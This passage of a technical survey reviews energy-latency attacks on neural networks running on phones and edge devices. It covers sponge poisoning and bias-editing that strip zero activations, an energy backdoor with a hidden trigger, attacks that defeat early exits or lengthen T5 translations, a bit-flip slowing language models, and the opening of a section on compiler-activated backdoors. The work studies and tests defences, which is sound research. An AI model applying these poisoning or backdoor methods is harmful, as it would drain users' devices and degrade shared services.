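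The app has to turn this cache on. LiteRT then recompiles only when necessary, and Google's examples are a new NPU compiler version, a new Android build, a changed model and changed compilation options. Google does not list a change in input size. An attacker who altered the model would cause one slow start, after which the cache would work again. An app without the cache presumably compiles the model every time it loads it, so an input that crashed the app could indirectly cause a compilation, though there is no published test of this.

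The driver must recompile the small programs that run on the GPU after an app update or a restart. Lee and colleagues add a full cache and unspecified system reasons as causes, but do not mention input size. However, TensorFlow Lite wrote some constants directly into these programs to make them faster, so a new input size may have required new programs.

On iPhones, the developer's settings determine whether an input can trigger re-optimisation. Core ML, Apple's system for running models, lets an app declare how often it expects input shapes to change. According to Apple's *MLReshapeFrequencyHint*, the default is "frequent", which avoids time-consuming optimisation for any one shape. If the developer chooses "infrequent", Core ML re-optimises its internal engine whenever the shape changes, if it can. Apple says this takes some time but does not specify how much.

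A developer might choose "infrequent" to use the Neural Engine, Apple's NPU. According to PyTorch, the Neural Engine does not support truly dynamic shapes, so Core ML falls back to other hardware when a model accepts a range of sizes. Apple's *Flexible Input Shapes* notes that, starting with iOS 17.4, the "infrequent" setting can allow such models to run on the Neural Engine. The model can then use the faster processor, but a new input size can trigger a delay. The setting may matter less for future apps. Crosley reports in *Core ML On-Device Inference* that Apple introduced a framework called Core AI in 2026 and named it as the direction for new neural-network work, though Core ML remains in use.

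### The delay measured on a phone

The strongest evidence from phones comes from *SoD²* (Niu, Agrawal and Ren, 2024). The paper tested three models on a Samsung Galaxy S21 with MNN, a mobile runtime that repeated its set-up whenever the input shape changed. It describes this as equivalent to recompilation and notes that TensorFlow Lite did the same. The table compares the sum of the measured parts of the set-up time with the run time, in milliseconds.

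| Model | CPU set-up | CPU run | GPU set-up | GPU run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-V6 (finds objects in images) | 1,164 | 476 | 32,284 | 102 |
| Conformer (recognises speech) | 139 | 926 | 74,194 | 1,193 |
| CodeBERT (processes program code) | 258 | 370 | 5,425 | 498 |

Changing the input shape made YOLO-V6 take over 300 times as long on the GPU as a run with an unchanged shape, but made Conformer only 15 per cent slower on the CPU. Memory allocation caused 84 to 99 per cent of the GPU delay, so calling it recompilation is a little misleading. Choosing and tuning kernels took between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds on the GPU. Even without the memory allocation, YOLO-V6 would have needed 1.7 seconds of preparation for a run of 0.1 seconds.

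Niu and colleagues treated this as a performance problem. They considered the delay acceptable when many consecutive inputs have the same shape, as in some video apps, but not when the shape keeps changing. Their system, SoD², analyses the model before it ships and expresses the size of each intermediate array as a number, a symbol or a formula where possible. It can then plan fusion and memory use without knowing the input size. On ten models it ran 1.7 to 3.9 times as fast as four existing systems, including MNN and TensorFlow Lite.

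Language models made this kind of solution necessary on phones, because their input grows by one token (a word or part of a word) at every step. A runtime that repeated MNN's set-up for every token would be unusable, so developers of language-model apps have had to handle changing shapes even without an attacker. *Transformer-Lite* (2024), a system for running language models on phone GPUs, also represents changing sizes with symbolic expressions.

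### Could an attacker force recompilation?

No one appears to have published an attack that slows a model by repeatedly changing the shape of its input, on a phone or any other machine. The closest demonstrated attack, *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changes a single bit in the part of PyTorch's compiler that decides whether to reuse compiled code. On a machine with a desktop GPU, four language models then gave exactly the same answers but took 97 to 125 times as long, with response times rising from about a second to between 76 and 107 seconds. Recompilation may not explain the delay, because a runtime that rejects compiled code may switch to slower general code instead. The attack also requires access to the same physical machine and does not involve the input's shape.

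On a phone, an input-level attacker would need an app that passes inputs to the model at their original size and a runtime that repeats its preparation for each new size. Many camera apps would not be exposed, because they scale every picture to the one size their model accepts. Apps that process speech or text are more likely to be exposed because their inputs vary in length, unless they pad every input to a fixed length.

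If both conditions hold, the attack might not need a supply of new sizes. torch.compile keeps earlier compiled versions, so returning to an old size takes almost no time. But Niu and colleagues describe MNN as repeating its setup at every change, so alternating between two ordinary sizes might have been enough to cause the delay each time. They did not test this, and newer versions of MNN may behave differently.

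The counter that made torch.compile recompile repeatedly is less useful to a model-level attacker when the model runs on ExecuTorch. The recompilation happens because torch.compile analyzes a Python program as it runs, and ExecuTorch removes the Python before the model reaches the phone.

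## Lost savings from zero activations

Image classifiers pass many zeros from layer to layer, and some processors save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An attacker can reduce the number of zeros by changing the input's content or the model's weights. Researchers have shown this repeatedly in simulated accelerators, but the one known test on phones produced conflicting measurements.

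### How skipping zeros saves work

Activations are the values that one layer of a network passes to the next, and activation sparsity is the share of them that are zero. Most of the zeros come from the function ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial* (Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan, 2020) found an activation sparsity of 48 to 74 per cent in the image classifiers it tested. Unlike zero weights, which are the same for every input, zero activations vary from image to image.

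Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so a zero-skipping processor never sends those multiplications to its arithmetic circuits. It may also store only the non-zero values, which reduces memory traffic. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cnvlutin, an early research design, ran networks 1.37 times as fast on average and halved their energy use.

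Suppose 60 per cent of a layer's inputs are zero. An ideal zero-skipping device does 40 per cent of the multiplications. If an attack lowers the share of zeros to 40 per cent, the device does 60 per cent of them, which is 1.5 times as many. In general, if the share of zeros falls from z to z′,

amplification factor = (1 − z′) / (1 − z)

A whole model slows down less than this because some layers receive few zeros even without an attack. In the small classifier from earlier, only the second convolution reads the output of a ReLU directly. With the same invented percentages, its 165,888 multiplications fall to about 66,400 normally and 99,500 under attack. The first convolution and the final layer need another 14,272 either way, so the attack increases the whole model's multiplications by a factor of about 1.41.

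An ordinary dense kernel does all 165,888 multiplications in both cases, because each instruction handles a block of neighbouring values and the zeros are usually scattered among them. Checking every value would break up the blocks and could easily take longer than the multiplications it avoided. Gu and colleagues note that standard GPU kernels generally do not skip scattered zeros, and that any saving depends on the hardware and the kernel.

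### Inputs that leave fewer zeros

Krithivasan and colleagues altered images so that a network would produce fewer zero activations but give the same label. They replaced the count of non-zero activations with a smooth approximation and used its slope to adjust each pixel. On a simulated Cnvlutin chip, images with changes too small to notice took 1.12 to 1.43 times as long as the originals. With changes of any size allowed, they took 1.37 to 1.59 times as long.

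On a simulated Arm processor with added zero-skipping circuits, which is closer to a phone's CPU, the attack increased latency by a factor of only 1.04 to 1.14. A general-purpose processor spends part of its time on loop counters and memory addresses, so skipping zeros saves less time, and losing those zeros adds less latency.

Shumailov and colleagues developed a similar attack at about the same time and named its inputs sponge examples. In their best-known result, the attack made Microsoft's online translator respond 6,000 times as slowly, according to *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025). But attacks on language models can work by making the model process or produce more text, which doesn't depend on zero activations. Te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) report in *The SkipSponge Attack* that the original paper's largest increase in energy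 for image classifiers was only 3 per cent. They also tried and failed to reproduce the paper's results, and note that its complete code is not public.

Müller and Quiring (2024) had more success in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*. They rebuilt both versions of the image attack and tested them on seven classifiers. The average share of non-zero activations differed from the published figures by about 4 percentage points for one version and 2 for the other. However, they did not measure energy.

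Their main finding is that sponge examples work because they are nearly uniform in colour. A convolution looks for patterns such as edges, so on a plain surface its results cluster around zero. Batch normalisation then shifts and scales them. In the notation used earlier, and with γ positive, a convolution result y survives the following ReLU if

y > μ − β√(σ² + ε)/γ

In common networks, this threshold is more often negative than positive. Suppose it is −0.2 and a plain image gives results between −0.1 and 0.1. None of them become zero. If a detailed image gives results spread evenly from −2 to 2, 45 per cent of them become zero. Merging batch normalisation into the convolution should not protect the model, since the results stay practically the same.

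An attacker hardly needs to optimise anything. Müller and Quiring generated images of faint random noise around a single shade in almost no time, while the older methods took between 23 minutes and over two hours per image. In ResNet-18, a standard classifier, 71 per cent of the values after ReLU were non-zero for these images, compared with 67 per cent for sponge examples and 59 per cent for ordinary photographs. The 100 photographs with the fewest zeros in a standard set of 50,000 reached 68 per cent. A phone may therefore already do as much computation for a photograph of a clear sky as for a sponge example.

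These results are consistent with the small increase in energy. *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) reports that near-uniform images raised the share of non-zero values after ReLU from 59.2 to 67.5 per cent in a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, but raised estimated energy by only 3.1 per cent. Much of that estimated energy evidently does not depend on the zeros. On MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, the same kind of image used slightly less energy than normal in one of two tests. An experiment can therefore reproduce the loss of zeros and still find almost no increase in energy.

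### Training a model to produce fewer zeros

Cinà and colleagues introduced sponge poisoning, the training attack mentioned earlier, which reduces the number of zero activations for any ordinary image. This could affect a developer who pays someone else to train a model, checks its accuracy and puts it in an app.

Training normally looks for weights that minimise a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Sponge poisoning subtracts a reward for non-zero activations:

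minimise over w: Σ L(x, y, w) over all (x, y) in D − λ Σ E(x, w) over all (x, y) in P

Here w stands for the model's weights, x for a training image and y for its correct label. D is the full training set, and P is the part of it for which the attacker can alter the training step. L is the ordinary loss, and λ sets how much the attacker values extra cost relative to accuracy. E estimates the number of non-zero activations:

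E(x, w) = Σₖ Σⱼ φₖⱼ² / (φₖⱼ² + s)

where φₖⱼ is the j-th output of layer k and s is a small positive constant. An exact count would jump from 0 to 1 as soon as a value left zero, and training needs a gradual slope to follow. With s = 0.0001, an activation of 0 counts as 0, one of 0.01 counts as 0.5 and one of 0.1 counts as 0.99. A smaller s brings the estimate closer to a true count but makes it harder to optimise.

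The formula also explains why the attack can preserve accuracy: it rewards having many non-zero activations, not large ones. When Cinà and colleagues rewarded large activations instead, as the earlier sponge attack had done, energy use barely rose or even fell, and in one test accuracy dropped from 77 to 19 per cent.

They tested the final method on two classifiers and three sets of images, using a simulator that estimates energy from the number of arithmetic operations and memory accesses. At the stronger settings, poisoned models used 1.22 to 1.57 times as much energy as clean ones. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points and sometimes rose. The attacker needed to alter the training step for only 5 per cent of the samples, and raising this to 15 per cent made little difference.

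The largest increase in energy use was close to the maximum possible. Zero-skipping normally cut the energy that VGG16, a large older classifier, used on face images to 62.7 per cent of the level without it. Losing the whole saving would multiply the model's energy use by 1/0.627, or 1.59, and the attack multiplied it by 1.57. The possible increase is smaller for models that save less from zero-skipping.

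Cinà and colleagues partly reversed the damage by training the model further with the sign of λ flipped, which penalised non-zero activations. For the face classifier, this lowered energy use below the original clean model's, but also lowered accuracy by one point. It worked less well on a VGG16 that recognised traffic signs, which still used 91 per cent of the energy it would have needed without zero-skipping, compared with 71 per cent before the attack. A full repair can take as much computation as training a new model.

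### Editing a finished model or adding a trigger

SkipSponge, by te Lintelo and colleagues, edits a model's biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results, and does not require control of training. Raising a bias pushes more values above zero, so the following ReLU sets fewer of them to zero. The attack runs a small sample of images through the model to find biases whose results are mostly negative. It then raises them step by step as long as energy use does not fall and accuracy stays within a chosen limit. Most of the effect comes from the first layers, which produce the most activations.

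In the simulator, SkipSponge raised energy use by 1.4 to 13.1 per cent, depending on the model and the images. The smallest increase was in a ResNet-18 whose accuracy fell from 57 to 52 per cent. The largest was in an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input. Sponge poisoning raised energy use by 0.1 to 38.6 per cent in the same tests. It did better than SkipSponge on most of the classifiers but worse on models that generate or reconstruct images.

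SkipSponge may be easier to apply to a phone model, because it needs only the model's parameters and a few images. It raised one classifier's energy use by 3.3 per cent using just five images. In principle, a model-level attacker could edit the biases in a model file taken from an app, although te Lintelo and colleagues worked with ordinary PyTorch models on a computer.

They also replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The models then used nearly the maximum energy even without an attack. Newer networks, including transformers, often use functions other than ReLU, so they may have few zeros for an attacker to remove.

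Brachemi Meftah and colleagues designed their energy backdoor to be harder to notice. A backdoored model should behave normally until an image contains a trigger, which is a faint brightness pattern laid over the picture. The first phase of training teaches the model to put images with the trigger in a separate class and to produce fewer zeros for them. The second phase removes this class and trains the model to label those images correctly again while still producing fewer zeros.

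Across two networks and two sets of images, the energy backdoor's trigger raised estimated energy by only 1.1 to 1.4 per cent compared with clean images on the same model. For a normal ResNet-18 on one of these sets, the ordinary image that used the most energy used about 4 per cent more than the one that used the least. In the worst case for accuracy, a MobileNetV2 fell from 72.7 per cent before the attack to 60.7 per cent on images with the trigger, which made the backdoor conspicuous.

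Research on the idea has continued for other kinds of hardware. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) applies sponge attacks to spiking neural networks, which communicate through brief pulses, and estimates how much energy the networks would use on Intel's experimental Loihi chip.

### The test on phones

In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, the phone study in the survey by Huang and colleagues, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 on small colour images in ten classes. They poisoned the models by altering the training step for a quarter of the samples. They then ran the models on two phones, one with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, a leading chip at the time, and one with the older Snapdragon 845.

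To imitate an app that processes a constant stream of images, the test app ran each model over its test images repeatedly. On the newer phone it made 100 passes, starting from a full battery. The phone was in flight mode, with other apps closed and the screen at its dimmest. Because the phone's chip soon got hot and slowed down, Wang and colleagues recorded the first ten passes separately.

They noted the drop in the displayed battery level, estimated how fast the battery drained with Google's Battery Historian tool, and had the app read the battery's voltage and current through Android. They did not use an external power meter. The table shows results for the newer phone. The time and power figures exclude the first ten passes, and the last column, calculated for this report, multiplies the published average power by the published average time.

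| Model | Battery used | Time (s) | Average power (W) | Energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, clean | 16% | 2,229 | 6.32 | 14.1 |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 1 | 17% | 2,027 | 6.98 | 14.1 |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 10 | 20% | 1,933 | 6.98 | 13.5 |
| MobileNetV3, λ = 20 | 21% | 2,033 | 7.08 | 14.4 |
| MobileNetV2, clean | 16% | 1,620 | 6.99 | 11.3 |
| MobileNetV2, λ = 10 | 20% | 1,626 | 6.89 | 11.2 |

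The attack worked well when measured by battery level, but had almost no effect when measured by voltage and current. The most heavily poisoned MobileNetV3 used 21 per cent of the battery instead of 16, an amplification factor of 1.31, and the factor for MobileNetV2 was 1.25. The voltage and current readings give factors of only 1.02 and 0.99. Including the first ten passes barely changes the result.

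The two measures disagree even for the clean model. Its average current multiplied by the running time is about 23 per cent of the battery's stated capacity, but the displayed level fell by only 16 per cent. At least one of the measures must be quite inaccurate. The study also gives only one figure for each setting and doesn't indicate how much results would vary across repeated runs.

The running times are also hard to explain by a loss of zero-skipping. Extra multiplications should make a run longer, but all three poisoned versions of MobileNetV3 finished 9 to 13 per cent sooner than the clean one, and MobileNetV2's time increased by less than half a per cent. The poisoned MobileNetV3 models drew more power for less time, as a processor does when it runs at a higher clock speed. The phone may have been cooler during those runs, but this is a guess, since the published tables contain no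 clock speeds or temperatures.

On the older phone, battery use rose from 16 per cent to 18 or 19 per cent for MobileNetV3, and from 14 to 16 per cent for MobileNetV2. Wang and colleagues considered this evidence too weak for a firm conclusion. They inferred from the contrast between the phones that those with more advanced accelerators may be more vulnerable to the attack.

The reasoning is sound for accelerators that skip zeros, since a chip that saves more by skipping them can lose more when there are fewer to skip. Krithivasan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared a simulated accelerator with a simulated CPU. But two phones of different generations also differ in cooling, battery and software. The description of the test app does not name a runtime or a sparse kernel, or establish that an accelerator ran the model. If the phone used dense kernels, poisoning could not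 have worked in the way the attack intends.

Wang and colleagues showed that someone can train a poisoned model and run it on a phone, but their measurements do not establish that it takes more energy or time to run. Later papers treat that increase as more settled than it is. The survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, for example, lists draining a victim's phone battery as a demonstrated effect.

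### Which phones skip zeros

Samsung has built NPUs that skip zeros. Wang and colleagues cite the NPU in the Exynos 9820, a 2019 phone chip. It ran 3.3 times as many operations per second on a network with 75 per cent zero weights as on one with none. Sponge poisoning targets zero activations rather than zero weights, so this figure does not measure the attack's possible effect. Müller and Quiring list a later Samsung NPU and research software for CPUs and mobile GPUs among designs that exploit zero activations. Wang and colleagues tested only Qualcomm chips, and no one seems to have published a test of sponge poisoning on a Samsung NPU.

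It is also unclear which current phone runtimes, if any, select kernels that skip zero activations, or how many zeros it takes to trigger that selection. An NPU may skip zeros in hardware without the runtime selecting a sparse kernel. On a CPU or GPU, someone has to write a sparse kernel, and the compiler or runtime has to select it.

The timing of that choice would affect how much an attacker could gain. A compiler can count zero weights before the model ships, but it can only estimate zero activations from sample inputs. Suppose a sparse kernel takes twice as long per multiplication as a dense one, so the two are equally fast at 50 per cent zeros. If the model normally has 60 per cent zeros, the sparse kernel takes 0.8 times as long as the dense one, so the compiler selects it. If an attack then cuts the zeros to 40 per cent, the sparse kernel takes 1.2 times as long as the dense one. The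 amplification factor is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. A runtime that could switch to the dense kernel without overhead would limit the factor to 1/0.8, or 1.25.

Quantisation could also weaken the attack, because sponge poisoning tends to produce many small non-zero values, and converting a model to 8-bit integers rounds the smallest values to zero. Krithivasan and colleagues tried something similar against their altered images by setting all activations below a threshold to zero. This had almost no effect unless they accepted a loss of accuracy, and even with a 5 per cent loss it reduced the attack's impact on sparsity by only 6 to 8 per cent. Poisoned models might respond differently, because their small values come from the weights rather than from a single altered image.

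## Lost savings from early exits and other branches

Zero-skipping saves arithmetic within a layer, while early exits let a network skip whole layers by stopping once its confidence in an answer is high enough. An attacker can remove this saving by altering the input to keep that confidence low. Researchers have shown this on several kinds of network, but no one appears to have timed such an attack on a phone.

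### How a network decides to stop

An early-exit network has small extra classifiers between its layers. Each one uses the intermediate values at that point to estimate a probability for every class. If the estimate is confident enough, the network returns it and skips the remaining layers. Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks*, describe a popular test of confidence from BranchyNet, a 2016 design. It calculates the entropy of the probabilities,

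H(y) = Σ y_c log(1/y_c), summed over all classes c

and the network stops if the entropy is no higher than a threshold τ. With ten classes and natural logarithms, the entropy is highest when every class has a probability of 0.1, which gives 2.30. If one class has 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, it is 0.50. With a threshold of 0.6, the network would stop in the second case and continue in the first.

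The small classifier from earlier could have an exit after its first convolution and ReLU. The exit would average each of the eight maps and combine the averages into ten scores. Stopping there takes 14,192 multiplications, about 8 per cent of the total. But with only eight averages to work from, the exit would probably make confident predictions for very few images, so the developer has to weigh how much an exit saves against how often the network can use it.

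Other networks skip individual layers, send the data to one of several sub-networks, or drop parts of an image that seem unimportant. In each case, a value computed during inference determines what the processor does next.

### What tracing does to a branch

A compiler that traces a model records only the path that its example input takes. *DyCL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affects four networks with branches, compiling them with TVM and ONNX Runtime and comparing the outputs with the originals' on 1,000 inputs each. The compiled versions gave a different result for 83 to 100 per cent of the inputs. The compiled version of an ordinary ResNet50, which has no branches, always matched the original. The worst case was SkipNet, an image classifier that runs or skips each block depending on the input. It has 2⁵³ possible paths, but the compiled version took the same one every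 time.

A model compiled this way would resist a slowdown attack because every input takes the same amount of computation, but its answers would be of little use. ExecuTorch avoids this problem with a special operator for data-dependent branches.

The tool DyCL prepares a branching network for an existing compiler. It unrolls the loops, works out everything that does not depend on the input, and cuts the program at each remaining "if". The compiler then turns each segment into code separately. DyCL also writes a host program that calls the segments and makes the decisions between them. Chen and colleagues tested it on nine networks with 100 inputs each, and every final answer matched the original network's.

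On two Nvidia Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and vehicles, the compiled networks ran 1.12 to 20.21 times as fast as the originals, which ran uncompiled in their usual framework. These figures therefore measure the benefit of compiling, not of branching. Compiling all the segments of a network took about seven minutes on average with TVM and two with ONNX Runtime. DyCL's own steps added less than 10 per cent to those times.

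### Three ways to compile a branch

A developer can compile each segment separately, as DyCL does, and have the host program select which one to run. The developer can also keep the branch inside a single compiled model and have the runtime evaluate it on the CPU; ExecuTorch has a jump instruction for this. A third option is to remove the branching and always compute the whole network.

The first two options have similar overheads. As with CPU fallback, each cut prevents fusion, and the CPU may have to wait for an accelerator to return the exit's probabilities. In the small classifier, only ten scores need to reach the CPU, but a runtime that treats the segments as unrelated models may also copy the 1,568 intermediate values out and back. Chen and colleagues found that such copying affects speed. Moving operators that only copy values or hold constants into the host program made the networks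 about 9 per cent faster on average with TVM and 4 per cent faster with ONNX Runtime.

Suppose a share p of inputs stops at an exit that takes a fraction r of the full cost, and the decision adds a fraction d. Then

average cost = p·r + (1 − p) + d

worst cost = 1 + d

If 70 per cent of inputs exit after using 30 per cent of the resources of a full run, and the exit decision adds no overhead, average use is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 100, or 51 per cent of a full run. An attacker who forces every input through the whole network raises this to 100 per cent, an amplification factor of 1.96. The table adds invented decision overheads of 2 per cent where the data stays on the accelerator and 10 per cent where the runtime copies it to the CPU and back. In a real system, either of the first two options could use fewer resources than the other.

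| Compilation choice | Average cost | Worst cost | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate segments, data stays on the accelerator | 53% | 102% | 1.92 |
| Branch on the CPU, data copied | 61% | 110% | 1.80 |
| Whole network every time | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

If deciding whether to exit early takes a lot of computation, an attack increases the total by a smaller factor, but only because normal runs already need more computation. An attacked run also needs more computation than the same network would without exits. Always computing the whole network prevents the attack but gives up the saving, so every run takes about as much computation as an attacked one.

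The worst case grows with the number of exits, because an input that reaches the end has usually gone through every exit classifier. *UniExit* (2026), a newer runtime for small devices, tries to avoid this by predicting how long each exit will take and routing inputs accordingly. For convolutional networks, its predictions were off by less than 1.8 per cent on average, and it used less energy than networks with many exit branches. The tests covered ordinary inputs, so it is unknown whether an attacker could mislead the routing.

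### DeepSloth

DeepSloth is an early attack on early exits, which Hong, Kaya and colleagues presented in *A Panda?* (2020). They first tried older attacks that cause wrong answers. These often made the networks stop sooner, because an exit can be confident and wrong. DeepSloth instead pushes every exit towards giving all classes the same probability:

minimise over v: Σ L(Fᵢ(x + v), u) over all exits i before the last

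Here x is the image, v is the change to it, Fᵢ(x + v) is the set of probabilities at exit i, and u gives each of the m classes a probability of 1/m. L is the cross-entropy, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In the main tests, the attacker knew everything about the model and could change each pixel value by at most 3 per cent of its range.

Hong and colleagues measured the attack's effect with a score called efficacy, the area under a curve that plots the share of images that have exited against the share of the full network's computation used so far. Efficacy is roughly the average share of computation that the exits save, so the invented example above has an efficacy of 0.49. DeepSloth reduced efficacy by 90 to 100 per cent on the networks they tested.

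The same percentage drop in efficacy can mean very different slowdowns. A version of VGG16 with 14 exits had an efficacy of 0.77 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the attack lowered it to 0.01. If we read efficacy as the average share of computation saved, the attack increased computation by a factor of 0.99/0.23, or about 4.3. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set where fewer images could stop early, efficacy fell from 0.39 to almost zero, which is an increase by a factor of about 1.6.

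The basic attack was easy to notice because it also cut accuracy, from 88 to 13 per cent for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. A variant that favoured the correct class kept accuracy at 81 per cent while lowering efficacy to 0.02. The attack was weaker when the attacker lacked full knowledge of the target network. Images made for a different type of network lowered VGG16's efficacy only to 0.63, or about 1.6 times the normal arithmetic.

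Hong and colleagues also considered a network split between a small device and the cloud. The device ran the layers up to the first exit and sent an image to the cloud only if the prediction at that exit had low confidence. The attack raised the share of images sent from 5 to 96 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 67 to 99.97 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. Average latency rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds on Tiny ImageNet.

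The averages almost exactly equal the share of images sent multiplied by 11 milliseconds, the estimated round trip to a nearby Amazon server, so they seem to leave out computation time on either side. By the usual definition, the amplification factors are about 22 and 1.5. As Gu and colleagues point out in their survey, the paper's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times instead compares the added latency with the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker spent altering each image on a server GPU.

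### Later attacks on branching networks

The survey by Gu and colleagues describes similar attacks on other branching networks. SAME slowed early-exit language classifiers by up to five times. DeSparsify forced image models that normally drop unimportant patches to keep them all, which increased the arithmetic by 44 to 100 per cent without changing the answer. Dropping patches changes array sizes during a run, so compilers that need fixed shapes can have trouble with these models.

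An attacker can also interfere with the exits during training. The survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues lists two attacks of this type on image classifiers, one of which, EfficFrog (2023), needs only partial control of the training. Someone who can edit a finished model may not need to retrain it, because the exit threshold is usually a fixed number in the model or the app. Setting a threshold that no input can meet would send every input through the whole network. The answers would come from the final classifier, so accuracy might even improve. This attack is an inference, and no one seems to have tested it on a phone model. Small rounding differences between compiled versions could also change whether an input exits early when its score is close to the threshold.

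### The translation test on a phone

After each token, a translation model branches. It loops back to produce another token unless it has produced an end marker or reached a maximum length. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) searched for tiny changes to a sentence that delay the end marker.

In one paper's test, a Samsung Galaxy S9+ translated a sentence 300 times with Google's T5 model, then did the same after a single character was inserted. The original sentence used less than 1 per cent of the battery. The altered one used 30 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent per translation, hence the paper's claim of over 30 times the drain.

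This attack was run on a real phone, but with only one pair of sentences. The ratio's denominator is also very small, a battery reading below 1 per cent. In the paper's tests on a computer, one-character changes raised T5's CPU energy use by 194 per cent, to only 2.9 times the original. The two versions of T5 in the paper's list of popular models stop at 300 tokens. A translation of this 29-word sentence probably needs at least 30, so the number of steps could rise about tenfold at most, unless the phone used a higher limit. Later steps may use more energy than earlier ones, which could explain part of the gap.

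The extra computation comes from the longer output, not from compilation. On a phone, the app would typically call the compiled model once for each token, so the attack increases the number of calls. A better compiler would make both translations more efficient but leave the ratio of their computation roughly the same.

The maximum length is therefore the obvious control. Of 1,455 public translation models that Chen and colleagues examined, 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than most translations need. They argue against a much lower limit because the length of legitimate translations varies widely. They instead propose a small classifier that inspects the encoded sentence before translation starts. It classified at least 87 per cent of the test sentences correctly and added at most 1 per cent to the running time. But they trained and tested it on sentences from the same attack, so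 it may be less accurate on sentences designed to evade it.

### Recent measurements on edge devices

Early exits may save much less energy in practice than DeepSloth's efficacy scores suggest. *Lightweight Remote Sensing Scene Classification on Edge Devices via Knowledge Distillation* (2025) measured the energy use of an aerial image classifier on a Jetson AGX Orin. Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one cut it by 48 per cent, from 144.8 to 75.3 millijoules per image. Early exits cut it by only 13 per cent. An attacker who removed that saving would multiply energy use by 1/0.87, or about 1.15.

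Exit classifiers add computation, so the average saving alone is not enough to calculate the worst case exactly. *A Comparative Study of CNN Optimization Methods for Edge AI* (2026) times images on three edge platforms, separating those that leave early from those that reach the final classifier. Dividing the final-exit time by the normal average time gives the largest slowdown that an attack on the exits could cause.

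*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed recent attack, which targets the choice between device and cloud. In the system it attacks, a small model on the device answers if the gap between its two highest class probabilities is large enough. Otherwise the device sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. Small changes to the images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent. In one version, the attacker only needed to know whether the device had sent an image, and used at most 31 such observations per image.

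The device runs its small model in either case, so the attack adds no computation on the device. It adds a transmission and a wait, neither of which the study measured on a phone. The clearest harm was to other users of the cloud model. In a simulation based on timings from an Nvidia A100 server GPU, with the server already near capacity, the 99th-percentile latency of their requests rose 10.46-fold. The survey by Gu and colleagues gives a range of 2.26-fold to 12.8-fold across traffic patterns.

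### Defences that protect the exits

Hong and colleagues tried training networks on attacked images as a defence. The best version of VGG16 kept an efficacy of 0.44 under DeepSloth, compared with 0.74 on ordinary images. By the same conversion as before, the attack then multiplied the arithmetic by about 2.2 instead of 4.3, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89 to 72 per cent, which few developers would accept. Gu and colleagues' survey reports a similar tradeoff for language classifiers. Training with randomly altered words brought the average exit under attack from layer 11.49 back to between 6.1 and 6.4, but lowered normal accuracy by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points.

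Cleaning the image before it reaches the network takes fewer resources. A defence called DefQ changes the camera's JPEG compression to remove the patterns DeepSloth adds. According to the survey, it restored early-exit rates to at least 85 per cent on three networks. DefQ's developers expected this kind of defence to keep working against an attacker who knew about it.

The *GateDrain* tests contradict that expectation. Gu and colleagues evaluated twelve ways of cleaning images, including JPEG compression, blurring filters and random resizing. Attackers normally use the model's gradient to find effective changes to an image, but the rounding in JPEG compression hides it. To compute their attack, Gu and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation and averaged over many random versions of the defences that used randomness. The device then sent at least 99.8 per cent of attacked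 images to the cloud with every defence. The tests covered the choice between device and cloud, not exits inside one network, and used standard JPEG rather than DefQ's modified version. But both systems depend on the model's confidence, so DefQ would need to pass the same kind of test before anyone relied on it.

A system can limit use of the expensive path without recognising an attack. *GateDrain* proposes such a limit for cloud requests, called Bounded Escalation. It allows each user a fixed number of requests and reserves part of the server's capacity for logged-in users. When the server refuses a request, the user gets the answer the device has already computed. An attacker with many identities can get around the per-user limits. An optional limit on all anonymous requests prevents this, but it also turns away legitimate anonymous users.

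An app could apply the same idea to early exits by limiting how many inputs per minute can continue past the first exit and returning the first exit's answer for the rest. This would cap the battery drain, but difficult images would get worse answers once the limit was reached. Whether exits are worth defending depends on how much energy they save. Always running the whole network would use at most about 15 per cent more energy per image for the aerial-image classifier, but nearly twice as much on average in the invented example.

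## Models built to behave differently after compilation

A compiled model usually computes very slightly different values from the original. An attacker can exploit this by building a model that answers correctly before compilation and wrongly afterwards, even though the compiler has no bug. Researchers have demonstrated this on servers and desktop machines. The same method might hide a slowdown until the model is compiled, but no one appears to have published such an attack.

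### Why compilation changes the numbers

A 32-bit floating-point number stores only 23 binary digits of its fraction, so a processor has to round most results, and the order of additions can change the sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two different orders and get sums that differ in their last bits. Compilers often change the order of arithmetic, for example when they fuse operators or divide a long sum among several processor cores.

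Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, illustrate the effect with a model of two operators, which they compiled with TVM. The original model computes

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

and fusion turns this into

0.1x + 0.2

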